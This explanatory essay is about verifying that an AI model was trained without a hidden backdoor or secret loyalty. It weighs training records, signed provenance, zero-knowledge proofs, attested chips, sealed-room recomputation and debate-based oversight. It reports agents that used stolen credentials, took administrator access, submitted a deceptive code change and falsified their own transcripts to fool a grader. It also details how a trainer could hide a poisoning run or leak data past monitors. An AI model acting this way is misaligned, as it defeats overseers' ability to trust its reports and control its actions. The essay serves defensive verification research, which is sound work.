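If the grader is deterministic and everything matches exactly, the weights are the same as they would have been if the original grader had never seen the reasoning. This assumes that the trainer didn't use the reasoning to decide which rollouts to keep.

An inexact comparison is much less convincing. OpenAI compared grades given with and without access to the chain of thought and found no easily measured effect. The reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence but thought it could still miss a difference in 1% of grades. He describes a case where the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marks down only those rollouts. That would be about 15 rollouts per million for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the review gives a figure ten times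 higher, apparently by mistake). In a very large run, even this might teach the model not to mention such things.

The reviewer put the chance that training had made the models hide anything so serious at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had about deploying them. But he said the report was "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed that OpenAI would choose its evidence selectively. Rival states would have to assume this. They would also want to know how much computation was used in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI left out because it is commercially sensitive.

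Verifying a claim about graders doesn't guarantee that the model's reasoning is honest. Redwood's review notes that training on a model's answers alone can change its chain of thought, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit the earlier model's habits.

Some outsiders are starting to get the access needed for this work. In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with four organizations that evaluate or study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will receive checkpoints, source code and training data as their work requires, and that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, another of the four, will test the claim that "training did not incentivize subversion". OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from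 its published findings, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

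## What do histories and process records add?

Much of what happens while people build a model doesn't show in its weights or training data. Shulman argues for keeping a full history because a longer false account is harder to keep consistent. He told 80,000 Hours that the more data there are about how a product came to exist, "the more places there are for there to be some slipup". A saboteur can take great care over faking one file, but faking months of code changes, job logs, meeting notes and test results is harder because they all have to agree.

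Histories and process records matter most when nobody can repeat the training exactly. They can also show things that a rerun can't, such as who chose a dataset and what reason they gave.

Suppose a cover story affects $k$ records, and each has an independent 5% chance of containing a mistake that an auditor notices. The chance of at least one such mistake is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 40% for 10 records and 92% for 50. But if the trainer generates all 50 from one invented timeline, the records will be consistent with each other, and checking 50 is little better than checking one.

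Honest records sometimes conflict too, because of typing errors and wrong clocks. An auditor who compares every pair among 50 records makes 1,225 comparisons. If 1% of those pairs conflict for innocent reasons, there will be about 12 discrepancies, and one more from a hidden step won't stand out, so the auditor has to find the cause of each.

Records are more useful if the trainer committed to them at the time. The trainer could send the verifier one hash every evening:

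$$c_t = H(c_{t-1} \circ r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is everything recorded on day $t$ and $c_{t-1}$ is the previous day's hash. Changing an entry for 3 March would change every later hash, and the verifier already has those. The trainer can still write a false entry on 3 March, but it has to know by then what story it will need in June. It can also leave something out. If the computing cluster numbers its jobs consecutively, a missing job at least leaves a gap.

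Independent records help because the trainer can't edit them. A cloud company's bills or an electricity supplier's meter readings could contradict the trainer's own logs. This is less reassuring when one state is verifying another's model, since the government that trained the model may also control the electricity supplier.

Checking histories and process records doesn't catch a saboteur who has nothing to falsify. Jia Tan did two years of real, useful work on xz Utils before planting a backdoor in it. Likewise, an employee could propose a subtly biased dataset, give a plausible reason and get approval, and the record of those steps would be accurate.

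### What open developers publish

An early example of a detailed training history is the logbook that Meta published in 2022 for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. Engineers on duty noted crashes, faulty machines and changes to the settings. The accompanying paper, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), reports that they restarted training manually at least 35 times in about two months, changed the learning rate partway through and briefly tried a different optimizer. But Meta wrote both the logbook and the paper, and it gave researchers the full-size model only on request.

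Newer open projects publish much more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The institute released the training data for each stage, intermediate checkpoints, training logs, and the code for preparing data and training. It also released the larger pools from which it selected the data, including 9 trillion tokens for pretraining. These pools let an auditor see what the developers left out, which matters because someone can plant a trait just by choosing among genuine examples. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model trained entirely on AMD's chips.

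The list of OLMo 3 materials doesn't include staff messages, electricity records or any outside party's account of the training. An auditor could study in great detail what the institute did, but would mostly have to accept its word that it did nothing else.

Marin, an open laboratory that began at Stanford, also publishes its decisions. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, say the project shares its experiments, settings and logs as well as its code and data. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links public discussions of experiments to their results and conclusions. A script updates that list and people then edit it, so an auditor would also want the unedited version. Marin keeps its code on GitHub, its models and data on Hugging Face, and its training runs on a third company's service. Those companies' timestamps should be harder for Marin to alter than files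 on its own computers.

The history of Marin's 32-billion-weight model shows how many irregularities a training run can have even when the developer is honest. Marin changed the batch size twice because the available chips changed. It tightened a limit on the gradients at step 56,400, then added another safeguard at step 72,233 and accidentally turned it off for a few thousand steps. By step 80,000 the training had become so unstable that the team tried rebuilding the optimizer's state, then switching to a different optimizer. It discarded both attempts, changed the architecture and continued from the old weights. An auditor looking for strange events would find many in a history like this, and a dishonest trainer could hide misconduct by describing it as another failed experiment.

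Marin's records also revealed a mistake that someone reading the code would have missed. Near the end of training, the model did surprisingly badly on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. With one standard prompt format, it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model, although it did much better with another format. The team found that some of the test problems had got into the training data. They had already changed the code to remove the file containing them, but the computers were still using an older stored copy of the dataset.

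So the code was a false record of the training data, and the test result exposed the error. Shulman had this sort of slip in mind, though here nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Catching it also took luck, because leaked test problems usually raise a score, and a slightly better result might not have made anyone suspicious.

In the same stretch of training, the loss suddenly moved to a new level and stayed there, although nobody had changed the data mixture. Marin concluded that a poor shuffling method had grouped similar examples together. A large secret change to the data might shift the loss in a similar way, but a few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of tokens probably wouldn't.

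### Hiding one extra training run

Suppose a trainer finishes an honest run, secretly fine-tunes the model on poisoned conversations and delivers the result. The parties can't repeat the training exactly, so the verifier has to look for signs of the extra run in the records. OLMo 3's figures suggest roughly how large those signs would be.

Training and testing the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or 1.38 million GPU-hours. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 conversations to plant a narrow loyalty in their models, which is 60 million tokens if each conversation has 1,000. At the pretraining speed Ettinger and colleagues report, 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU, one pass through the conversations would take 8.5 GPU-hours, or about an hour on a server with eight GPUs.

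| Record | Sign of the extra run | Would an auditor notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The delivered weights differ from the last logged ones | Yes, if the trainer had already committed to those |
| Compute logs | 8.5 GPU-hours without a declared purpose | Probably not from the total alone |
| Power use | About 10 kilowatt-hours | No, because the whole cluster uses that much in about 30 seconds |
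| Staff messages | Requests for data, machines or help | Only if several people were involved |
| Evaluation results | The delivered model gives different answers from the logged ones | Probably, if the log contains full answers |

Total computing time is a poor check because large runs waste so much of it. OLMo 3's main pretraining stage used about 977,000 GPU-hours. At the reported speed, its 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken only 779,000. Crashes, restarts and other engineering problems took up the remaining 198,000 hours, enough for more than 20,000 of these hidden runs. The institute also tried four learning rates in fine-tuning and kept the best result, so the trainer could pass off a hidden run as a discarded trial.

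An individual job is harder to explain away than a total. If the trainer calls the missing 8.5 hours a failed test, the auditor can ask who started it, what data it read, what it was testing and where its output went. Each answer should agree with other records from the same day.

The evaluation results could be the most useful record. Suppose the trainer tested the honest model on 10,000 questions and committed to every answer and random seed. The verifier can run the delivered model on the same questions with the same seeds and compare the answers token by token, allowing for rounding. The extra fine-tuning might barely change the average score but alter the wording of many answers. To hide this, the trainer would have to repeat the evaluation with the altered model and replace every copy of the earlier results, which the daily hashes would prevent.

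All of this depends on when the hidden run took place. If it came before the first committed checkpoint and evaluation, those records would already describe the altered model, so they would show no inconsistency. The trainer would then have to present the hidden run as part of a declared stage, which the verifier could repeat in full. One of OLMo 3's fine-tuning trials used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, so repeating it would cost only about $18,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

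### Signatures and a model's ancestors

A digital signature connects a record to whoever made it. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature from a file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool in 2025 that signs a list of hashes covering all of a model's files. The signature shows who vouched for the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show how the signer made the model.

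With signed provenance, the developer signs a statement for each stage of training that gives the hashes of the starting weights, data, code and result. The result of each stage should be listed as an input in the next statement, so an auditor can follow the chain back to the beginning. A dishonest developer can sign a false statement, but can't later deny having made it. The evidence is stronger if a separate organization runs the computers and signs its own statement about what they did.

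Most published lineages are simpler than this. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the checkpoints it used and identifies each by a hash of its files. One OLMo 2 lineage, for example, starts with a base model and continues through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Another researcher can use the list to get the same files, but the hashes don't prove that each checkpoint was trained from the one before it.

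The same list includes Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The institute can document its own work, but Meta hasn't published Llama's training data. An auditor tracing Tülu 3's origins will therefore find that Llama's history is mostly private.

A model's history also includes the models that wrote its training data. OLMo 3's training data include reasoning examples written by other models, including QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has published that model's weights but not its full training data, so even one of the most open releases depends on a model that outsiders can't fully audit. Subliminal learning is less of a worry here, because OLMo 3 didn't start from the same weights as Alibaba's model. But a model that writes training data could still include ordinary poisoned examples, which don't require shared starting weights to work.

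If every model learned from five others, going back three generations gives up to 155 ancestors to check. The real number would be smaller because developers often use the same few teachers. The auditor can stop at any model that both parties have already audited, much as GNU Guix builds its software up from one tiny program. Web text is harder to trace because pages written after 2022 may contain unlabelled model output.

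### Human witnesses

A trainer can order its staff to falsify a log, but then the staff know about it. A whistleblower might also reveal a training run that appears in no record, and the chance of this depends on how many people know about the run. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days only one person kept the run going. As AI agents take over more engineering work, hidden training may require even fewer people.

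Whistleblowers also need protection. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It would offer little protection to someone in a secret government project, who might go to prison for talking to a rival state. The rival would also have to consider whether the whistleblower was telling the truth or deliberately spreading a false story.

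Shulman recommends having people whom the different factions already trust help create, train or audit a model. They would see events as they happened and wouldn't have to rely on a history that the trainer put together later. They could receive the daily hashes and watch the parties choose the random seed. They could also pick a job at random and ask the engineer about it that afternoon, leaving the engineer little time to invent a story.

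AI companies have begun to accept a version of this. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. In June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing and for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, but not secret loyalties, so an evaluator might do the agreed work well without ever looking for one.

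Evaluators also depend on the company for access, and the company may limit what they publish, as OpenAI can under its agreement with Apollo Research. A rival government would probably want its own inspectors, with the right to report everything to their superiors.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders have used an AI company's records to try to work out what happened inside it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

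With two kinds of record, the investigators could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they contained only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board.

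OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time selecting them by whether they mentioned the message board. An auditor should ask for a simple rule like this from the start, because it leaves the company less room to choose what outsiders see.

Some of the agents had falsified their own transcripts to fool the program they thought would grade them. They found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such changes in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests, such as making a command that should have printed "REAL" appear to print "SPOOFTEST". METR couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

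The agents didn't seem interested in altering their recorded reasoning, even though at least 20% of them clearly discussed tampering with their transcripts there. This fits Shulman's argument well, because they worked hard to falsify their transcripts but left a record of what they were doing. A saboteur who had read METR's report might be more careful.

The message board's contents may also have changed before anyone saved them. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had made important changes. The investigators could have checked this if OpenAI had been sending hashes of the board to an outsider every day.

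OpenAI supplied all the data, set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information from the report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

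The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to try to trace such behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. A full investigation could take weeks or months. An audit for a secret loyalty would be harder, because the auditors wouldn't have an attack to start from.

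Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, and the model produced over a thousand pages of analysis. It sometimes missed large amounts of data or reported differences that didn't exist. It was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied.

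### Questioning an untrusted model

Shulman thinks an untrusted model can still be useful if a weaker but trusted one questions it. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone might take a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Similarly, a country that is behind in AI might have its own model check the arguments and evidence of a rival's more advanced one.

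Shulman suggests setting rules that make lying difficult. The stronger model might have to state its predictions in advance, show recordings of experiments, give consistent answers and respond to cross-examination. Developers could test the rules by training a strong model to lie while following them, then seeing whether a weaker judge catches the lies. He doesn't expect this to be as good as a model that both sides trust, but thinks it might be enough for some critical questions.

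Experiments on debate give this idea some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without the debate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

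However, a government questioning its rival's model may not have two opposing experts, because two copies of that model could share a secret loyalty and cooperate to hide it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Human judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Shulman's proposal is closer to consultancy, although the weaker party's model could partly serve as the opposing expert.

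Other results are less encouraging. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a weaker model could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 10.0% of the time in a game about finding backdoors in code. The ratings use a chess-style scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about 91% of games.

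METR's investigation shows a risk of using one copy of a model to check another. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that summarized the event didn't make clear how deceptive this was. When METR asked a second copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents had approved it.

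A strong model can also mislead without saying anything false. Shulman gives the example of journalists who stir up hatred by reporting true stories about one group's misdeeds and leaving out everyone else's. A judge that checks each statement separately would find nothing wrong. Committed records help because the weaker model can search them for evidence the stronger one left out.

Cross-examination works best for claims that come with evidence a weaker model can check, such as a mathematical proof, a flaw in a program or a loophole in a draft treaty. It is much less useful for finding out whether the stronger model has a backdoor, because there is no short proof that it doesn't.

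## Can training be verified without handing over the data?

Wiblin raised an objection to his own proposal: in many of the most important cases, one party won't want to hand over its data. A training set may contain customers' conversations and military documents, and may reflect years of work on choosing what to include. The trainer may be able to let the other side check the training without letting it take the data away or even see it. If not, the two sides can train a new model on data that neither needs to hide.

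| Route | What the verifier learns | What it has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | That data it has never seen produced the weights | The mathematics, and some independent evidence that the run took place | Far too high for every step of a large run |
| Attested chips | The same, from a statement signed by the chip | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | Little extra computing |
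| Sealed room | A short result in an agreed format | Its own computers and guards | A guarded site and the computing for the rerun |
| Joint training | Everything | Its own computers | A new training run, and probably a weaker model |

A proof or a signed statement only connects the weights to the data, so a person or a program still has to read the data to check for poisoning.

### Inspecting OpenAI's data in a lawsuit

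Plaintiffs suing an AI company have already inspected its training data without taking it away. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and its lawyers wanted to find out which articles were in the training data. In autumn 2024, OpenAI let the Times and the Daily News, which had brought a similar case, search the data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that ran on systems OpenAI controlled.

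The terms were stricter in a parallel case brought by a group of authors. Their lawyers and experts could read the data only in a secured room at OpenAI's office, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes, but couldn't copy any of the training data into them.

On 14 November, after the publishers' team had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not their names and folders. The publishers told the court that this made the files useless for showing where their articles had gone into the models, and that they had to redo a week's work. They said they had no reason to think OpenAI had erased the results deliberately. OpenAI replied that the publishers had asked for the settings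 change that caused the problem, and that it didn't think any files had been lost.

Two rival states would find it much harder to accept such an explanation, and they would have no judge to settle the dispute. An inspector needs to control the computer that does the searching, or at least keep a copy of its results that the other side can't erase. The publishers also had an easier task than an auditor looking for a backdoor, because they had the text of every article they were looking for and their software could search for matching passages.

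### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the data would never leave the trainer's machines. The trainer commits to its data, starting weights and finished weights by sharing their hashes, then produces a proof that running the agreed training program on that data turns the starting weights into the finished ones. The verifier checks the proof against the hashes and learns nothing else about the files.

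For this to be useful, checking the proof has to take much less work than repeating the training. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, and there is a simple way to check a product without computing it again. Suppose the trainer claims that $AB = C$, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Computing $AB$ in the ordinary way takes $10^{12}$ multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

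$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

which takes only $3 \times 10^8$. These proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers that wraps around at a large prime $p$, as a clock wraps around at 12. If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the test passes with a probability of at most $1/p$.

Here the verifier still sees the matrices. In a zero-knowledge version, the trainer commits to them and proves that the committed values would pass the check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) warns that sumcheck, a technique used in many of these proofs, isn't zero-knowledge by itself and needs a suitable commitment scheme to avoid leaking information.

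Researchers have used such proofs on small networks. *zkDL* (2023) reports proofs that took less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) needed about 15 minutes per update for an image classifier of the same size, trained on 16 images at a time. But Kaizen also merges the proofs of separate updates into one short proof, as *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains. The verifier can check that proof in about 130 milliseconds, however long the training took.

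The obstacle is the time the trainer needs to produce the proof. At Kaizen's 15 minutes per update, proving 350,000 updates one after another would take ten years. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took at least 350,000 updates, and the model has 160,000 times as many weights as Kaizen's classifier.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At the prices assumed earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining would then cost $6.5 trillion. The paper also points out that earlier systems prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs did. GPUs round their results, but the proofs need exact arithmetic, so each proof is about a converted copy of the model.

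Their own design, published in June 2026, avoids proving the whole run:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the model's architecture, data and starting weights.
2. During each step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results from every layer.
3. Devices on the cables between servers hash what the servers send each other. Without this, the trainer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never happened.
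4. The auditor picks a step. The trainer loads the weights it saved for that step and repeats the calculation on its own GPUs.
5. The trainer proves that the repeated results match the published hashes, and that randomly chosen numbers among them follow from the inputs with the GPU's actual rounding.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run, mostly because deterministic kernels are slower. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. They expect a working proof of concept to take about three years, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't be used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

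It also checks only samples, so like any spot check, it would probably miss a single false step. Its advantage is that the trainer can keep the data and architecture secret.

A trainer could in principle also prove that an agreed AI model had processed every document and flagged nothing suspicious. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fastest existing system needs up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If each pass covered 2,048 tokens, proving that such a model had processed 33 trillion tokens would take 16 billion proofs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that could cost $8 billion, compared with a few million dollars to run the model without proofs. Proving that a simple keyword filter had run would cost far less, but the filter would miss much of what the model would catch.

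### Chips that sign what they ran

Some processors can produce signed statements about the programs they run, which is called attestation. It is part of confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Attested training would work roughly like this:

1. The parties agree on a training program and record its hash.
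2. The trainer loads the program into the protected part of its processors.
3. Each processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key that only it should have.
4. The program hashes the data as it reads them and the weights when it finishes, and the processors sign those hashes too.
5. The verifier checks the signatures using public keys that the manufacturer vouches for.

This would cover every step of the run without anyone having to repeat it. The hardware needed is already on sale. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that Nvidia's recent AI chips support confidential computing. It also describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which organizations inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data without revealing that data to one another.

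Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to start with, and for commercial models. But nobody designed it to withstand attacks by a great power, and he says it might be foolhardy to assume that the United States or China would fail to break it.

Academic researchers broke this kind of hardware protection in 2025 with cheap equipment. In the WireTap attack, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue placed a device between an Intel processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption always turned the same value at the same address into the same scrambled value, so the researchers could recover the processor's secret signing key by watching for repeats. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that cost about $50 to redirect the processor to the wrong part of its memory.

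The TEE.fail attack, published in October, worked on newer memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers also used stolen keys to bypass Nvidia's attestation, so AI programs could run without protection while appearing protected.

Intel and AMD answered that their protections aren't meant to stop physical attacks. That may satisfy a company that rents computers from a cloud provider it mostly trusts. But in an audit between rivals, the trainer owns the building and can open any machine in it. With a stolen key, it could sign a false statement that its processors had used the clean dataset.

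The verifier could post guards to stop anyone from opening the machines. It would still have to trust the manufacturer, which is difficult if the manufacturer is in the rival's country. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a new chip designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

### Repeating the work in a sealed room

In another approach, each side brings its own computers and the two sets check each other, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya proposes this design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He recommends against trying to build a processor that rival states could both trust, pointing out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

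The only shared parts are simple enough for people to inspect. The most important is the optical splitter, which copies the light in one glass fibre into two and contains no electronics in which to hide anything. The simplest kind is two fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine the join under a microscope.

An audit would go as follows:

1. A device called a network tap sits on every cable between the trainer's data centre and the outside world, and hashes everything that passes.
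2. The hashes go to the verifier through a splitter, which gives the trainer an identical copy. The trainer computes the same hashes itself to confirm that the tap isn't sending anything else.
3. The trainer stores the original traffic.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The trainer brings the matching data into a sealed room on its own site, with the weights and settings needed to repeat the work.
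6. Each side's computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare it with the record.
7. If both sides' computers reach the same verdict, a short result leaves the room through another splitter.

The audit can fail in three ways. If the trainer can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the audit outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the trainer may have lied or there may be a technical fault. If the two sides' computers disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties have to find out why. Cankaya doesn't say how they should do this. It would be difficult to negotiate, and the audit would do little to deter cheating if a trainer could blame every mismatch on a fault.

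*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail. Network messages contain arbitrary values, such as the number at which a connection starts counting, which the trainer could use to smuggle information out. The tap replaces these values with random numbers that the two sides generate together, as they would a training seed. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule so that nobody can hide a signal in the timing.

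The largest remaining leak is through the text that the AI models produce, because a check that allows for rounding leaves the trainer some choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact arithmetic would nearly eliminate this leak. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

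These figures cover results leaving a data centre that serves customers, because Cankaya and colleagues mainly want to stop states from running secret workloads. Someone planting a backdoor needs to get information in, and the design leaves the problem of hidden incoming messages to later work. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used total roughly two megabytes, which the trainer could hide in a handful of image files. The trainer might also have put the documents on a disk before anyone installed the taps.

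To rule this out, the parties would have to repeat all of the training in the sealed room, using only the declared data. But a room with 200 GPUs would take nearly four years to repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. A full rerun would require something more like the secure neutral data centre that Harack proposes, which both sides would oversee.

### Reading the data inside the room

A sealed room also lets the verifier's AI model read the data without the verifier seeing them. It is hard to decide what the model should be allowed to report, because a model that can describe what it finds can also reveal the trainer's secrets, while a yes-or-no answer tells the verifier very little about why the model flagged a problem.

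As a compromise, the verifier's model could report the identifying numbers of suspicious documents. Identifying one document among 33 billion takes 35 bits, so a list of 250 would take about one kilobyte. The trainer could then show those documents to the verifier or explain why it won't. A dishonest verifier could build its model to flag harmless documents whose numbers spelled out a secret. A kilobyte is too small to hold a training set or a set of weights, but it could hold a password or an encryption key, so the trainer would have to keep those out of the room.

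Such a reader would be less effective than an investigator with full access. An AI auditor in the room could question the model and adapt its tests, as Egler and colleagues' most successful auditors did, but a human expert couldn't look over the evidence and suggest a new line of inquiry.

The trainer would also want to study the reader before letting it into the room, and Cankaya's computers can be set to run only software that both sides have signed. This makes it hard to keep the reader secret, and an attacker that has seen a reader can design poison to get past it. But if the trainer has already committed to its data, it can't use what it learns about the reader until it trains its next model.

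### The pilots

No one has yet shown that a complete system of this kind works. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated part of their tap in software but hadn't built it when they published the design. They expected a small demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. But much of the technology exists. Cankaya mentions in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange already uses taps built from programmable chips.

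Two companies are running pilots. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is building a recomputation system on one rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the system combines network taps with DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' method for checking a model's output. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped.

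The other company, the startup Lucid Computing, is installing two servers with eight H100 GPUs each in a government-funded research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists three things it wants to verify: where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. Lucid relies on attestation to identify the model, so the 2025 attacks are directly relevant. The institute will try to break the system without showing Lucid its plans first, and will publish the results even if they are embarrassing. The project is due to last 18 months. Lucid also offers researchers a test site in Sunnyvale, California, where its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one installed cabinet.

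Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It cites an assessment by Amodo that rates work on securing the recomputation servers as not on track and attempts to break recomputation systems as not started.

Neither pilot is designed to find a planted behaviour, and some of their targets would be too loose to detect one. Lucid hopes to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. Its 16 GPUs provide 384 GPU-hours a day, so a 10% error would be about 38 GPU-hours, while the hidden fine-tuning run described earlier needed only 8.5.

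An alternative called traffic shaping would have the same problem. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into small groups of chips and limiting the traffic between them, so that the chips can be used to answer users' questions but not to train a frontier model. This needs no recomputation and could help enforce a ban on large training runs. But someone could still fine-tune a loyalty into a model on a single server, without sending anything to the others.

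### Is this the audited model?

The same tools can show whether a hosted model is the one the parties audited. A chip can sign the hash of the weights it has loaded, and the signature can be trusted provided nobody has stolen the chip's key. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from the committed weights, although 15 minutes per pass is too slow for everyday use.

The sealed room seems the most promising for two states. The verifier picks an answer that the tap has hashed, and the computers in the room generate it again from the audited weights. If the trainer had swapped in another model, the new answer would probably differ from the hashed one. The computers can also check the system prompt, which a hash of the weights doesn't cover. Reproducing the answer requires the complete input, so the trainer has to supply the prompt, and the computers can compare it with the one the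 parties agreed on.

Checking random answers would expose frequent swaps but, like spot checks of training, could easily miss a rare one. A verifier that is also the customer can do better, because it knows which answers matter. Suppose a foreign ministry asks a rival's model 10,000 questions and plans to act on 20 of the answers. It can have all 20 repeated in the sealed room before acting. A swap that affected only those 20 would then be as easy to catch as one that affected all 10,000.

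### Training a model together

The two sides could avoid most of these difficulties by training a new model on data that both can read. They would choose the data together, then set the seed and compare their runs as described earlier. Each side would finish with its own copy of the weights.

They could start from the data and code that the Allen Institute published for OLMo 3. Its pool of pretraining data is more than a quarter the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set. Repeating pretraining at the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost each side about $13 million in computing at the prices assumed earlier, plus the cost of post-training and staff.

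A government that knew the project was coming could still poison public data by filling websites with material meant for the model. The parties could therefore use web archives from before anyone proposed the project, which would also contain less text written by other AI models. Each side could veto any source it distrusted. The parties could then use the joint seed to draw documents at random from the remaining sources, so that neither side could plant a trait by picking particular documents.

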